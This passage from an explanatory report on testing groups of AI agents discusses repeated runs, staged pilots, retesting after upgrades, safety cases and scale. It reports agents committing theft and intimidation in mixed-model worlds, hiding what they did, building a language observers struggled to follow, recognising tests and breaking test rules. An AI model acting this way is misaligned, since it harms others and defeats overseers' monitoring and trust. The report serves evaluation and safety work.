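This conclusion is weaker if the designers keep changing and retesting the group until it passes. A hub that forms in 5% of runs has a 4.6% chance of not appearing in a set of 60. If the designers made five changes that had no effect and ran a new set after each, they would have a 21% chance of getting at least one set with no hub. They should therefore report every attempt and keep some tasks aside for a final test that they run once.

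### Simulated worlds that run for weeks

Some structure may take longer than a simulated month to form. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who work for the start-up Emergence AI, argue that most tests of agents last minutes or hours, while deployed agents may run for weeks or months. They built Emergence World, a simulation that runs continuously.

Emergence AI's first comparison used five worlds with ten agents each. According to the company's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the agents had the same roles and starting conditions in every world, and only the underlying models differed. This was a sensible control, but a difference between two worlds could still be due to chance, because there were so few worlds and one early quarrel could affect all ten agents in a world for the rest of the run.

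The trade publication Verdict reports that Claude agents followed the rules in a world where every agent was Claude, but committed theft and intimidation in one that mixed models. If this result holds up, a test in which all the agents run on one model may be a poor predictor of how they will behave with other companies' agents.

Emergence World 2, which the company released in September 2026, ran for 16 days. Barkley reports that it had seven identical worlds, each with a different model, and that the researchers added shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. The agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide what they were doing, and developed a language that the researchers found hard to follow.

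Because the worlds started out identical, the design controlled for the setting. Barkley's report mentions neither repeated runs nor worlds without shocks, and both would be needed to support a conclusion about causes. The agents might have developed the strange language even without shocks. Running all seven worlds with and without shocks, three times each, would take 42 runs. Until someone does this, Emergence World 2 is best treated as a vendor's demonstration. It can suggest what to look for in a controlled test, but it can't show how often agents start to hide things.

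Emergence AI says that coordination over long periods tends either to settle into a pattern or to fail outright, and asks whether early records can be used to predict which will happen. If so, a tester could run many short worlds and continue only the ones that look worrying.

### Pilots and retests

Reid and colleagues recommend moving through four stages: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a small pilot with extra controls, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage tests the conclusions of the one before. If the hotel agents never overrode a planned check in simulation but overrode one in the first week of a pilot, the company should find out why before expanding the pilot.

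A pilot can give false reassurance because people usually watch it more closely than the full deployment. An employee who confirms every order at the first hotel may correct misunderstandings between the agents without noticing a pattern. The company could reduce supervision in steps, checking every order at first, then one in five, then one in twenty, while keeping the spending limit low. It should also record each correction, because those failures would have gone through without supervision.

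A passing result applies only to the group tested. Reid and colleagues consider an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool effectively a different agent. They suggest rewording prompts during testing, without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour changes. If small rewordings make a hub appear or disappear, a run that found no problem applies only to the exact wording it used.

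Groups of agents also need retesting after an upgrade. A company that moved Table-Critic from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-5 would have improved its accuracy in ordinary use from 78.3% to 87.0%. But the new version would nearly always have failed if its prompts contained a misplaced instruction to trust another agent. After a small change, a company might first repeat the checks that the old version came closest to failing, but a change of model calls for repeating all of them.

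### How developers use such tests

Some of the best evidence for staged testing comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered, and the company paused access. It then turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole run, and restored limited access.

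OpenAI reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is the company's own account, but the method is sensible because a test based on a real incident starts from conditions known to cause trouble. OpenAI also writes that a test should match the kinds of task and run lengths found in deployment. A test of a group should also match the number of agents, the mix of models and the shared resources.

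In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to check its safeguards. Testing at a smaller scale first could also work for groups of agents, as long as the company testing them looks for signs that behaviour is changing with scale.

Test results can also form part of a safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that developers first argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then argue the same about interactions between subsystems. Single-agent tests support the first argument, and group tests support the second.

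The second argument is harder to complete because developers must list the interactions that could cause harm, and they may not anticipate emergent structure. Comparing the planned and actual graphs helps because it reveals any large departure, even one nobody predicted. For the hotel agents, developers could then state in the safety case that the remaining departures are known, that perturbing them caused no serious failure, and that the claim holds for twelve agents with these prompts and models.

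### The problem of scale

A tester can run the hotel group at full size, but nobody can test a group of 100,000 agents sixty times before deployment. The tester can instead run groups of 3, 6, 12 and 24 agents to see whether hubs form more often as the group grows. If they are still becoming more common at 24 agents, the tester has no good reason to assume that the increase will stop there. Even a flat trend is only weak evidence about larger groups, because some groups of language-model agents changed their behaviour only at much larger sizes.

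The objection is therefore right about what tests can predict, but a company can limit its deployment to what it has tested. It could run 100 separate groups of 24 agents instead of one group of 2,400. If each group has a 1% risk of failure in a month, the company should expect about one failure a month, which it can plan for. This works only if the groups really are separate, so the audit has to cover every resource they share. The company would also lose any benefits of a larger group. If it needs the larger group, it can expand in steps and treat each step as another test.

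### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research with OpenAI, studies whether models covertly pursue goals of their own. It reports that models' growing ability to recognise tests complicated the results.

Test recognition is a bigger problem in groups because one agent that recognises a test can tell the others. If each of twelve agents independently has a 5% chance of recognising a test, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Copies of one model would probably recognise the same clues, so they might all notice the test or all miss it.

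Agents that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. The OpenAI agents on the July message board knew they were taking a test and broke its rules anyway. A failure still shows that the group can fail in that way, even if the agents suspected a test. A clean result is weaker evidence if they might have behaved well because of that suspicion.

Testers can make agents less likely to recognise a test by using past tasks, real documents and ordinary delays. They can also search the transcripts for remarks about being tested, though an agent may suspect a test without writing it down. A stronger check is to take the same measurements in the simulation and the pilot, such as how often buyers follow one another's comments. If the agents behave much better in the simulation, they may have recognised the test, or the simulation may have left out something that matters. Either way,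 the company can't rely on the simulated rate and should keep the pilot small until it has found the reason.
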